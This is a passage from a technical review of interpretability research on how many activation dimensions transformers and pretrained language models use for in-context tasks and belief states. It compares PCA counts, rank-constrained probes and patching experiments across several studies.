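dimensions. The subtracted ones come from normalization, as in the triangle. With five processes of three coordinates each, the joint representation needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions and the factored one needs $5 \times 2 = 10$. Each additional three-state process roughly triples the first number and adds 2 to the second.

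The simplest example has two processes with two states each. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that each process is in its first state, the joint representation stores $pq$, $p(1-q)$, $(1-p)q$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$. These four numbers vary in three dimensions, because $pq$ is not a linear function of $p$ and $q$. The factored representation stores only $p$ and $q$, and the network can compute the four joint probabilities from them as long as the two processes are independent given the tokens. Both representations have two degrees of freedom. Similarly, the joint beliefs about five processes would lie on a curved surface with 10 degrees of freedom that spans 242 linear dimensions. A nearest-neighbour estimator should therefore give about 10 for either representation, and only a linear count can distinguish them.

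Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer of width 120 on these sequences and ran PCA on the residual stream after the last layer, pooling all token positions. Before training, about 100 components accounted for 95% of the variance. Early in training, this count dropped below what the factored representation needs, then levelled off at 11. A joint representation is predicted to need 135 components at this cutoff, rather than 242, because its smaller components carry little variance.

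| | Width | Components for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Joint prediction | – | 135 |
| Factored prediction | – | 10 |
| Transformer before training | 120 | about 100 |
| Transformer after training | 120 | 11 |
| Simple recurrent network after training | 32 | about 10 |
| Simple recurrent network after training | 64 | about 16 |

To find the subspace for each process, the researchers varied that process's sub-tokens while holding the other four fixed, then ran PCA on the activations. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions in total when counted separately, and the pooled data needed 12 components, so the subspaces shared few directions. These counts do not prove that the subspaces are orthogonal, since two lines at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. A separate measure based on the angles between the subspaces does support orthogonality. The overlap fell markedly during training for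 all ten pairs of processes, though only in the first two components of each.

The output layer may partly explain the low count. A token's probability is the product of its five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, which the unembedding can read from five separate subspaces. The exact logarithms need at most 12 dimensions, two for each three-token process and three for each four-token process. The network could therefore have shown about 12 dimensions at the end even if its middle layers had used a joint representation. The token embeddings are evidence against such a representation. After training, the embedding matrix had only about 12 non-negligible singular values, and its main directions sorted the tokens by their sub-tokens, so the network had already separated the five processes before the first layer.

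Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embedding and unembedding layers and left the layers between them at their random starting values. These networks still learned tasks such as modular addition and bracket matching, and their activations were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces. Low-dimensional activations alone are therefore not evidence that the internal layers have learned anything.

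### The width sweep

Shai and colleagues also trained transformers with widths from 48 to 480, to test whether the network at width 120 used a factored representation only because the joint one did not fit. The joint representation needs 242 dimensions, and even the 135 that carry 95% of its variance are too many for a width of 120. At width 480, the full joint representation would take up only about half of the residual stream, but the variance curve still followed the factored prediction. Using sequences of 33 or 101 tokens instead of 8 also made no meaningful difference.

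This is the cleanest test of whether spare width changes the number of dimensions a transformer uses, because the task stays the same and its required dimension is known. On this task, a fourfold increase in width did not push the network towards the joint representation. Shai and colleagues show the result at width 480 as a curve and call it qualitatively similar, but they don't give a count. The result rules out a jump towards 135 dimensions, but not a small increase over 11.

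Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single vector forward, did use more components when they were wider. On the same five processes, a simple recurrent network's 95% count was about 10 components at width 32 and about 16 at width 64. Neither width is large enough for the joint representation, so a switch to it cannot explain the increase. At width 256, which is large enough, the curve was still much closer to the factored prediction. The 95% count can therefore grow with width even when the task stays the same, though this may depend on the architecture.

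Shai and colleagues also tested whether transformers use a factored representation even when doing so makes their predictions worse. They replaced each token with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. A corrupted token carries no information about any of the five processes, and the input does not show which tokens are corrupted, so the network's beliefs about the processes should become correlated. A factored representation cannot store this correlation. For every noise level up to 0.5, the 95% count first fell to about 10 within hundreds of training steps. With noise of 0.05 or less, the final variance curve stayed close to the noiseless one. At higher noise levels, the count rose again later in training.

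They interpret the early drop as an inductive bias, a built-in tendency of transformers to represent the world in separate parts. The drop would also fit a more general explanation, that gradient descent tends to learn first whatever reduces the loss fastest. Here that may be the state of each process on its own, with the correlations adding a smaller improvement later. Either way, the measured dimension depends on how long the network has trained, so comparisons between pretrained models of different sizes would ideally hold the amount of training constant as well.

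### When the hidden state is a fixed task

The hidden states discussed so far change from token to token, but a rule in a prompt usually stays the same throughout. The same mathematics applies to a hidden state that never changes. With $K$ possible tasks, the belief state is a list of each task's probability given the context, and it needs $K-1$ dimensions.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested whether transformers represent tasks in this way. They trained networks of width 128 on three kinds of sequence: rolls of a biased six-sided die, Markov chains over six symbols, and noisy linear functions of six input variables. A task is a particular die, transition matrix or set of regression weights, and each sequence comes from one task. Their task vector $\theta_k$ is the centred average activation for task $k$ after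 a long context, so $K$ of them span at most $K-1$ dimensions. Yan and colleagues then fitted each activation as

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average activation at position $t$, $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token, and the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. With three tasks, the fit was close in most layers, and the weights tracked the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for each task. The activation starts near the middle of a triangle and moves towards the corner for the correct task as the context grows. It works less well at the end of the network. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain model, the fit explained only 60% and 52% of the variance, because much of the activation there encodes the next-token prediction. The choice of layer therefore affects how well a task subspace describes the activations,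 even in a network this small.

To test whether the network uses the triangle, they replaced the task part of the activation with a random mixture of task vectors and compared the output with the prediction for that mixture. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two (0 means identical distributions) fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. When they kept the plane but assigned the wrong corners to the tasks, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20, so the position within the plane mattered as well as the plane itself.

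The two dimensions here come from the number of training tasks. A six-sided die has five free parameters, a linear function of six inputs has six, and a transition matrix over six symbols has thirty. A network trained on three dice needs only two dimensions to tell them apart, but it must track five numbers to estimate the bias of any six-sided die. The number of dimensions a network uses for a rule can therefore depend on whether it picks from rules it saw in training or works out a new one from the context.

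### Why new tasks may need other dimensions

Yan and colleagues observed both kinds of behaviour in the same network. Three main tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of minor tasks, up to 1,024, shared the other 10%. With few minor tasks, the network's predictions resembled a weighted choice among known tasks, but with many they came closer to an estimate made from the context, such as the frequency of each face of the die. The activations for new tasks also moved out of the subspace of the three main tasks until they were nearly orthogonal to it.

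A packing argument gives one reason why a network may have to leave this subspace. Suppose that the correct predictions can vary in $d_0$ independent directions. If one halves the spacing between the tasks that the network must distinguish, about $2^{d_0}$ times as many of them fit in the same range. If the decoder, the part of the network that turns activations into predictions, is not too steep, clearly different predictions need activations that are some distance apart. A bounded region of a $k$-dimensional subspace has room for only about $2^k$ times as many points when the spacing halves. When $d_0$ is larger than $k$, the subspace runs out of room at a fine enough spacing, and some activations must lie outside it. The simplified form of the theorem is

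$$\text{largest distance from the subspace} \;\ge\; \frac{c-\delta}{L} - \frac{C}{2^{d_0/k}-1},$$

where $\delta$ is the prediction error, $L$ is the steepness of the decoder, and $c$ and $C$ are positive constants that do not depend on $d_0$ or $k$.

The theorem applies only to networks that already predict new tasks well, and it does not imply that the activations leave at a right angle. In the experiments with dice and Markov chains, $d_0$ is 5 (the six next-token probabilities sum to 1) and the three main tasks give $k = 2$. The second term is then about $C/4.7$ and the theorem's assumptions limit the first term to at most $C/8$, so the simplified bound is negative and rules nothing out. The full version, which allows finer spacings, is stronger, but the evidence for a separate subspace in these networks comes mainly from the measurements.

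Yan and colleagues removed the task subspace in the middle layers and measured how much of the benefit of context the network lost. They then searched the directions orthogonal to it for a small subspace that mattered for other tasks, and removed that instead. In the table, 100% means that the network lost all of that benefit, and higher values mean that it did worse than without context.

| Sequences | Task subspace removed: main tasks | Task subspace removed: new tasks | Second subspace removed: main tasks | Second subspace removed: new tasks |
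|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear functions | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing the same number of random directions reduced performance by only 2–3%. Yan and colleagues searched for the second subspace only among directions orthogonal to the first, so the two are orthogonal by construction. Removing the task subspace hardly reduced performance on new tasks, which is more informative than this orthogonality. Low overlap alone would mean little, because two small random subspaces of a wide network are almost always nearly orthogonal. In these networks, however, the subspace for new tasks started inside the task subspace and separated from it during training.

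Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, seem at first to report the opposite, that a transformer fails on tasks outside the span of its training tasks. They analyzed a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, on linear functions $y = w^\top x$ plus noise. A task is a vector $w$, and the training tasks come from several subspaces that together span $q$ of the $d$ dimensions. For this layer the prediction reduces to

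$$\hat y = v\, x^\top Q K^\top c, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i,$$

where $v$, $Q$ and $K$ are learned weights. With standard normal inputs, the average value of $c$ is $w$ itself, so the examples in the prompt give the layer a noisy copy of the rule. After training, the layer handled new tasks anywhere in the $q$-dimensional span, including directions between the training subspaces from which no training task came. Outside the span, its error depended on the angle to the training subspaces.

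The two results are compatible because Kwon and colleagues refer to the span of the regression weights, while Yan and colleagues refer to the span of the activations. In the regression experiments with many minor tasks, the training weights already span all six dimensions. A new set of weights therefore lies within their span, even though its activation lies outside the subspace of the three main tasks. In both settings, a network can handle an unlimited number of tasks with a limited number of dimensions if the tasks share a small set of parameters.

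Yan and colleagues also varied the network width, from 32 to 512. As they added minor tasks, wider networks still switched from choosing among known tasks to estimating new ones, but they did so later. When the amount of training data per minor task was held fixed, the switch disappeared over the range they could test. They conclude that the amount of data per task, not the network's capacity, drives the switch. Their sweep measured behaviour, not dimensions, so it complements the sweep by Shai and colleagues but doesn't replicate it.

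### What carries over to pretrained models

These experiments show that PCA can recover a known dimension to within one or two, at least when one task takes up the whole residual stream. They also show that the dimension can follow the structure of the training data even when the transformer's width changes fourfold. This is evidence against the claim that wider transformers must use more dimensions for the same task.

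The result could differ in a pretrained model, whose residual stream carries much more than the rule. Shai's transformers had to track only 10 numbers in at least 48 dimensions, so they had little need to let subspaces overlap. Shai and colleagues expect the pressure to factor to be extreme in the largest models, because a joint representation of so many variables could never fit. This is a plausible extrapolation from their theory, but they did not test it. Natural tasks also have no known $d_n$, so nobody can compute the joint and factored predictions for a task like "translate into French".

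Some rules may not have a compact representation. Yan and colleagues used a balanced string of brackets as the task and hid its characters among random tokens. Whether a bracket must close can depend on one that opened long before. The trained network tracked the entire sequence of brackets so far, and a running count of open brackets left 58–84% of the variance in its activations unexplained. The network had no stable task vector like those found for dice and Markov chains. The triangle picture still held, however, for Markov chains that depend on up to 10 previous tokens.

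Yan and colleagues also looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using word tasks such as antonyms and English-to-French translation. As the number of examples in the prompt grew, the activations moved towards the vector for the correct task. Activations for variants that transformed the words unnaturally stayed nearly orthogonal to the task subspace. This subspace usually fit best in the middle layers, but Gemma-3-4B was an exception. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts listed statements by one of three personas, and the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This resembles Bayesian updating, but there is no exact posterior to compare it with, and the researchers did not intervene on the pretrained models' activations. Three personas also span at most two dimensions in a model of any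 size, so this test cannot show whether larger models use more dimensions.

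## Variance and probe measurements in pretrained language models

Researchers studying a pretrained model usually start with a variable whose value they know for every input, such as a word's part of speech, and ask how many dimensions of the activations they need to predict it. They can either search for the directions that predict the variable best or add principal components in order of variance until the prediction stops improving. On the same activations, the first method can give 1 dimension and the second 100.

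### Restricting a probe's rank

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, turned the first approach into a general method, building on earlier studies that had limited a probe's rank in exploratory experiments. They multiply the activation $h$, which has $D$ coordinates, by a matrix $\Pi$ with $d$ rows before passing it to the probe. The probe therefore receives only $d$ weighted sums of the coordinates, and it cannot detect any difference between two activations that lies outside the corresponding $d$ directions. They train $\Pi$ and the probe together, once for each $d$ from 1 to 32 and then for 64, 128 and so on up to $D$. If $A_d$ is the accuracy on held-out data with $d$ directions and $A_D$ the accuracy with the whole vector, the dimension is

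$$k_{\text{probe}} = \min\{d : A_D - A_d \le \alpha\},$$

with a tolerance $\alpha$ of 5 percentage points.

Hernandez and Andreas's probe is a small neural network, which can separate many classes in few dimensions. In principle, 45 clusters could fit on a single line, so the number of labels does not set a minimum number of dimensions. Linear probes did slightly worse, and Hernandez and Andreas conclude that the variables lie in low-dimensional subspaces but are arranged nonlinearly within them.

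They tested BERT, a transformer with a width of 768, and ELMo, an older recurrent network with a width of 1,024. The probe had to predict a word's part of speech (45 classes), the grammatical relation between two linked words (also 45), or which other word in the sentence a word depends on. These are properties of words and pairs of words, so the results are little evidence about rules that hold for a whole prompt. Each task also had a control with arbitrary labels, such as a random tag for each word in the vocabulary. The table gives the number of dimensions for BERT, with the control in brackets.

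| BERT layer | Part of speech | Grammatical relation | Word it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 4 (26) | 6 (256) | 13 (7) |
| 1 | 5 (128) | 6 (256) | 17 (9) |
| 4 | 6 (128) | 5 (256) | 13 (10) |
| 8 | 7 (256) | 5 (64) | 13 (12) |
| 12 | 10 (256) | 6 (24) | 20 (11) |

For the first two tasks, the controls needed many more dimensions than the real labels, so the low counts are not simply a property of BERT's vectors. The third control is an exception, and Hernandez and Andreas suspect it was too easy because it has only three labels. The dimension count is also defined relative to each probe's own best accuracy, even when that accuracy is poor. At layer 12, the count for the arbitrary relation labels was 24 dimensions, but the probe got only 20% of those labels right.

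The subspaces can also be nested. In many layers, the directions that distinguish kinds of verb formed a subspace of the part-of-speech subspace, with roughly half its dimensions. But in BERT's layers 0, 1 and 4, no such smaller subspace was enough to distinguish kinds of noun.

### Many neurons, few dimensions

A model can represent a variable in few dimensions that still involve most of the activation's coordinates. Hernandez and Andreas trained a ten-dimensional probe, then deleted coordinates of the activation one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. The probe needed more than half of the coordinates to stay within 5 points of the best accuracy. The variable could still occupy ten or fewer dimensions, because a single direction can have a nonzero weight on every coordinate.

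The same distinction applies to a study that appears to be evidence against compact representations. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) argue that information about whether an answer is correct is spread over many neurons. They gave three 7-billion-parameter models multiple-choice questions with each candidate answer in turn, and averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens. They trained a probe on these averages to predict the gap between the probability the model gave that answer and the ideal value, 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. They penalized large weights in the probe, which favours combining many weak signals over relying on a few coordinates. Removing individual features found by sparse autoencoders had a negligible effect.

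However, the target here is a single number, and a linear probe for one number uses a single direction. Miao and colleagues report that networks with one to three hidden layers did 0.5–0.75% worse than linear probes, and that deeper networks brought no further gains. One direction therefore predicted the target about as well as their nonlinear probes did. Their results are good evidence that no single neuron or feature carries the signal, but they do not show that the signal needs many dimensions.

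### How far down the spectrum a variable lies

A variable encoded along one direction can still require many principal components to recover when they are added in order of variance. Suppose a residual stream has 2,048 dimensions and covariance eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a yes-or-no variable accounts for all the variation along the 100th component and affects no other. A rank-constrained probe needs one dimension to predict the variable perfectly. That component holds only 0.12% of the variance. The first 99 components hold 63%, but a probe trained on them performs at chance, so counting components in order of variance gives 100 dimensions.

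The most detailed count of this kind in a pretrained model comes from *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Dai and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and a width of 2,048, long sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models. Unlike the transformers in the previous section, which had trained on their process, Qwen3 had to infer the process from the prompt. At positions from the 4th symbol to the 2,048th, they computed the exact belief state, projected the residual stream onto its top $k$ principal components, and fitted a linear regression to predict the belief state from those $k$ values.

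They repeated this for nine processes at every layer, with $k$ between 4 and 128 and with the full stream. Accuracy on held-out sequences levelled off at about 64 to 128 components. Processes whose symbols nearly determined the hidden state needed very few components, while those with noisier symbols needed more. A plausible reason is that when the symbols are less noisy, the belief depends mostly on the current symbol, and the current token's identity accounts for much of the variance in the stream. With noisier symbols, the model has to combine evidence from many earlier positions, and the result may account for less of the variance.

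These processes have four hidden states, so a belief has three free numbers, and the linear regression that predicts it uses at most three directions, even from the full stream. The figure of 64 to 128 is the number of high-variance components needed to contain most of those three directions, not the dimension of the belief itself. A rank-constrained linear probe on the same activations would give at most three dimensions.

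Ordinary PCA can miss a lot in the middle layers, where small values of $k$ worked worst. In a separate test with three hidden states, 9 components gave good predictions in layers 0–3 and 20–26, while 243 components gave nearly perfect ones from layer 1 onwards. The belief was present in the middle layers, but largely outside the nine directions of highest variance. Someone who kept only the leading components would have concluded that the model stops tracking the hidden state halfway through its layers and resumes later.

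The process that generates a sequence stays fixed while the belief changes with every symbol. The closest quantity to an in-context rule in this study is a table of weights for predicting the next symbol from the last four, which a simple learning algorithm would estimate from the sequence so far. The error in reading this table from the activations fell with every increase in $k$. However, Dai and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on sequences from a single process, so the true rule never varied, and the estimated weights differed only because each sequence was a different random sample. The experiment therefore does not measure how many dimensions the model uses to tell one process from another.

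### Ranks in the hundreds

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) found much larger numbers for concept hierarchies, such as Osaka being part of Japan and Japan part of Eastern Asia. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* covers places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics in four models. The models learned these relations in training, and the prompts contained five worked examples.

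In Llama 3.1 8B, they took the hidden state at the last token of the child's name at layer 12 and approximated the computation from there to layer 21 as multiplication by a matrix $W$ plus a constant. They obtained $W$ by averaging the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer 21 vector with respect to the layer 12 vector, over eight examples. To get a direction for "part of Japan" at layer 12, they applied an approximate inverse of $W$ to the layer 21 representation of Japan and averaged the results. They then assigned each new place to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the place's vector.

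The dimension count comes from the inversion. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a strength called a singular value, and the approximate inverse uses only the $k$ strongest:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad W_k^{\dagger} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, v_i u_i^\top.$$

Sakata and colleagues varied the number of directions, $k$, and scored each setting by how often it identified the right parent and how often adding the directions changed the model's answer as intended. The best values of $k$ were 128 for Llama 3.2 3B (width 3,072), 160 for Llama 3.1 8B and 192 for Qwen3 8B (both width 4,096), and 256 for Qwen3 14B (width 5,120).

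These ranks are more than ten times BERT's counts for part of speech and grammatical relations, but they measure something else. Dividing by a small $\sigma_i$ magnifies any error in that piece, so beyond some rank each further piece adds more noise than information. The best $k$ balances information against noise, and presumably depends on how accurately eight examples determine $W$. The matrix also describes everything the later layer takes from the child's vector, including much that is unrelated to the parent.

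The directions for the parents can span far fewer dimensions than $k$. The location data have five regions directly below the root, and their five directions span at most five dimensions, whatever the rank of the inverse. At the level where cities belong to countries, the Llama 3.1 8B data contain 168 parents, so their directions could span more than 100 dimensions. A single figure of 150 to 250 for "the hierarchy" combines levels whose upper limits differ by a factor of more than 30.

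### Low-dimensional activations during a task

A model's activations may also occupy few dimensions overall while it performs an in-context task. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, ran PCA on the residual streams of six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. They used six word tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation, with 200 prompts of five examples each. After rescaling every vector to the same length, they found that 30 components explained 40–90% of the variance in residual streams with around 5,000 dimensions.

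This count describes the activations at all the tokens of the prompts, and the rule contributes little to it. Each analysis covered one task, so centring the data removes anything the task adds equally to every token. The remaining variance comes from the words and their positions in the prompt. With the eigenvalues from the earlier example, the first 30 components would hold 49% of the variance, which is within the reported range, but would carry no information about the variable on the 100th component.

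Lee and Vijayan looked for a link to the task by testing, for each component, whether an answer's coordinate was a linear function of the coordinates of the question word and the separator token. In the best three cases for each model and task, the average $R^2$ was between 0.65 and 0.99, compared with 0.01–0.02 when they shuffled the answers. The components with the best fit were not necessarily those with the most variance. In GPT-NeoX-20B on antonyms, for example, the fit was consistently high for component 9. The test is weaker than the high values suggest, because question words, separators and answers may all drift in the same direction as the prompt gets longer. This drift would give a high $R^2$ even if there were no relation between a particular word and its antonym, and shuffling the answers would remove that effect too.

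They also altered the last token's vector along the three best-fitting components in five intermediate layers. This changed the answers of GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia on 96–100% of prompts, while an equally large change along the three worst-fitting components changed 1–25%. Gemma 3 27B changed its answers on 70%, 72% and 9% of prompts in the three tasks, against 0–6% for the worst-fitting components. These directions clearly affect the output, at least in the three older models. But a changed answer may not be the answer to a different task, so the result does not show that these directions carry the rule.

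Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for abstract rules more directly in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They built sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA in two vocabularies with no words in common, for example "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a linear probe on one vocabulary to classify the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other. In Qwen3-8B, transfer was best in the middle layers, where a probe for word identity did worse. A probe that transfers cannot rely on particular words, so this is better evidence of a rule representation than accuracy on familiar words would be.

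Zhang and colleagues also report that these representations are compact, because the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states falls in the middle layers. They estimated this dimension from nearest-neighbour distances, using the model's solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rather than the ABBA sequences. The layers with the most transferable rule information therefore also have relatively few degrees of freedom on another task, but these results do not give a dimension for the patterns themselves. The same qualitative trend appeared in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

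Other measures give higher estimates of dimensionality in the middle layers. Dai and colleagues needed the most components there, and Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio in Llama 3 rose towards the middle of the network. The findings could all be correct, since a curved surface with few degrees of freedom can extend into many linear dimensions. But nobody has tested this explanation on a single model with a single set of prompts, and the differences may simply come from the data.

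### Information that the model does not use

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, as with most of the formatting tokens that Li and colleagues tested. Several studies in this section include similar cases.

Dai and colleagues tested this by patching activations from one sequence into another. They compared a process with noisy symbols and slowly changing hidden states with one in which the latest symbol nearly identifies the state. In layers 0–2 on the noisy process, the belief was easy to decode, but replacing the entire residual stream at that position did not move the prediction towards the new belief. Later layers can presumably reconstruct the belief from earlier positions, which the patch leaves unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicts these sequences less well, a probe decoded the belief accurately, but patching the full vector failed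 altogether.

The clearest case involves a rival algorithm, a bigram predictor, which guesses the next symbol from the current one alone. Eight components of Qwen3's activations were enough to decode the bigram predictions for both processes. Changing the activations to match a different bigram prediction steered the output when the latest symbol was informative, but had essentially no effect when the model needed a longer history. From decoding alone, one would have concluded that the model uses bigram statistics in both cases.

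Concept hierarchies show a similar gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions learned in one domain often identified parents in another, but adding them to the activations changed the answer far less often than within the original domain, and almost never for some pairs of domains. In Qwen3 14B, the method found the right parent for 76% of organisms, but interventions succeeded in only 12% of cases. A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, since the result may also depend on the prompt. With a plainer prompt, the success rate for organisms in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 57% to 80%.

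The correctness probe detects useful information that the model does not fully use. Miao and colleagues added the probe's prediction to the probabilities the model assigns to the answers, without changing the activations. This raised accuracy by 10% on average, and by 14% on four benchmarks that the probe was not trained on. If the model had already made full use of this information, the correction would not have raised accuracy.

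Decoding a variable can also take more dimensions than controlling the output. In the later layers of Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the top eight components was enough to steer the model's predictions on both processes, but decoding the belief as accurately as possible took up to 128.

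## Replacing a task subspace and watching the output

A probe can find a subspace that the model does not use, so several groups have replaced the activations in task subspaces and measured the effect on the output. Published experiments of this kind have used subspaces of 6, 73 and 1,180 dimensions, with the smallest found for the simplest family of rules.

### The attention heads behind "add k"

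In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3-8B-instruct with five examples of the form "x → y", where y was x + k and k was the same in all five. The inputs ranged from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30. Because all 30 rules apply to the same inputs, the model can't infer k from the query alone, whereas in a country-to-capital task the country's name might already suggest the answer. The model answered 87% of the queries correctly.

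The researchers first looked for the attention heads that carry k to the final token. For each of the 1,024 heads, they averaged the output at that token over 100 prompts with the same k. Writing $\bar a_{h,k}$ for the average output of head $h$ under "add k", they built a function vector as a weighted sum,

$$v_k = \sum_h c_h\, \bar a_{h,k}, \qquad 0 \le c_h \le 1.$$

They added $v_k$ to the residual stream a third of the way through the network, on a prompt that contained only "x →". Gradient descent adjusted the weights $c_h$ to make x + k as likely as possible, while a penalty on the sum of the weights pushed most of them to zero. Only 33 heads kept a weight above 0.2. Adding the unweighted sum of their outputs gave 85% accuracy, while the 33 heads that ranked highest on Todd's measure gave 31%. On five values of k that the search had not used, the weighted sum reached 87%, against 92%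 for ordinary prompts.

Many of the 33 heads seemed to carry something other than k, perhaps the information that the answer should be a number. To test this, Hu and colleagues replaced a head's vector for a particular k with its average over all 30 values, which keeps what the rules have in common and removes k. Doing this to 30 of the 33 heads still gave 79%. Leaving only two heads intact gave 61%, and leaving one gave 21%. The three important heads are in layers 13 and 15.

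These heads also matter on normal prompts. Averaging out k in all three while the model read five examples cut its accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to three other heads chosen at random from the 33 left accuracy at 86% or more in 19 of 20 draws. But 43% is still far above what a model with no information about k could achieve, so some of that information must reach the output without passing through these three heads.

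### What the six dimensions encode

Each head's output has 128 dimensions. Hu and colleagues ran PCA on each head's 30 average output vectors, one per rule, and found that six components held 97% of the variance. When they kept only these six in each head, accuracy fell from 79% to 76%. Thirty averages could have spanned 29 dimensions, so the number of rules does not explain the low count. But six is the count for a single head, and three six-dimensional subspaces could together span as many as 18 dimensions of the residual stream.

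A linear transformation turns the six coordinates into waves that vary with k, with periods 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave with period 2, 5 or 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so these four waves depend only on the units digit of k. The two slower waves encode the rough size of k, which separates 7 from 17 and 27. The evidence for their exact periods is weaker because k stops at 30. Over that range, a wave with period 50 completes little more than half a cycle, so it is hard to tell from a smooth trend.

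Interventions support the division into digit and size. When Hu and colleagues kept only the four units dimensions in the strongest head, the model usually got the units digit right even when the whole answer was wrong. When they removed those four dimensions instead, most of the wrong answers had the wrong units digit. Contrary to prediction, removing the period-2 direction, which should encode whether k is odd or even, hardly increased errors of any kind. They suggest that parity is easy to guess. The direction may also be redundant, because the two waves with period 10 already distinguish all ten digits, and the digit determines the parity.

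Each rule in this family is defined by a single number, k, but its representation takes up six linear dimensions in each head, much like the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A head's output is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so one can trace where the head gets k by computing what each token adds within the subspace. The largest contributions came from the example answers. Each pointed most strongly towards the vector for its own example's y − x, even when y − x differed between examples in the same prompt. Across prompts, the signals from different examples were mostly negatively correlated. Hu and colleagues interpret this as later examples correcting errors from earlier ones, but they did not test this by intervening on individual examples.

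Two other models show the limits of this method. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the best three heads reached only 29% accuracy, compared with 91% for ordinary prompts. The first eight components held most of the variance in those heads, but the heads account for only a small part of how Qwen infers k. In Llama-3.2-3B, one head's output, multiplied by 5, gave 95% accuracy, although the model got only 64% from five examples. An added vector can therefore affect the output more strongly than normal processing does, so a high score does not show that the vector is equally important in an ordinary run.

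### Seventy-three dimensions for 34 relations

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested a more varied family of tasks, 34 factual relations such as country to capital. They begin with a theory of linear regression in which the rules are weight vectors $w = U\beta$, where the matrix $U$ has $r$ columns. When $\beta$ is estimated from $M$ noiseless examples, the error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{r}/M$ whatever the full dimension of the inputs, although irrelevant input directions can add a separate error. The theory gives a reason to look for a small subspace in a language model, but it does not predict how many dimensions that subspace has.

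They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples and recorded the residual stream at the final token at layer 30, close to the end of its 32 layers. The activations form the rows of a matrix $H$. The rows of a second matrix $Y$ represent the correct answers, using the unembedding vector of each answer's first token. From these they computed

$$C = \frac{1}{n}H^\top Y = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i w_i^\top.$$

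The vectors $u_i$ are directions in the residual stream, ordered by how strongly the activations along them vary with the answers. Tang and colleagues kept the fewest directions that accounted for 98% of the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$, which was 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions, depending on the run.

They then patched activations from an intact prompt into a baseline run on the same query. The paper describes the baseline both as a prompt with shuffled answers and as one with no examples. The table also includes a check on Qwen2.5-7B and another on a task whose examples show whether to translate an English word into French or Spanish. For the translation task, the baseline prompt asks for the other language.

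| Accuracy (%) | Llama-3-8B, relations | Qwen2.5-7B, relations | Llama-3-8B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.0 | 32.5 | near 0 |
| Intact prompt | 66.0 | 57.0 | 73.0 |
| Whole vector patched | 65.5 | 57.0 | 52.6 |
| Subspace patched | 60.5 (73 dimensions) | 53.0 (45) | 29.6 (92) |
| All other dimensions patched | 40.0 | 21.0 | 0.7 |

In Tang and colleagues' main experiment, 73 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the gap between the baseline and the intact prompt, while the other 4,023 recovered none of it. When they replaced the subspace's value with its value under another relation, the model gave that relation's answer 58.8% of the time. The rate was 2.3% when they replaced a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% when they replaced one fitted to unrelated relations, about the same as the 2.5% rate with no intervention.

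The number of dimensions fell from 69 to 61 as Tang and colleagues used more examples to estimate the subspace, and stayed at 61 or 62 for samples of 150 to 210. They attribute the extra dimensions in small samples to noise. Varying the number of examples in the prompt from 2 to 12 gave counts between 68 and 74, with no trend.

The other dimensions carry more information about the task than the 0% suggests. In a separate test, the researchers took the change in activation produced by adding examples to a prompt and injected it into a run without examples. With 12 examples, the part inside the subspace gave about 66% accuracy and the part outside gave 58%, compared with 75% for the full prompt. If the accuracy without examples was again around 40%, the dimensions outside the subspace recovered about half the gain.

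### The rule or the answer?

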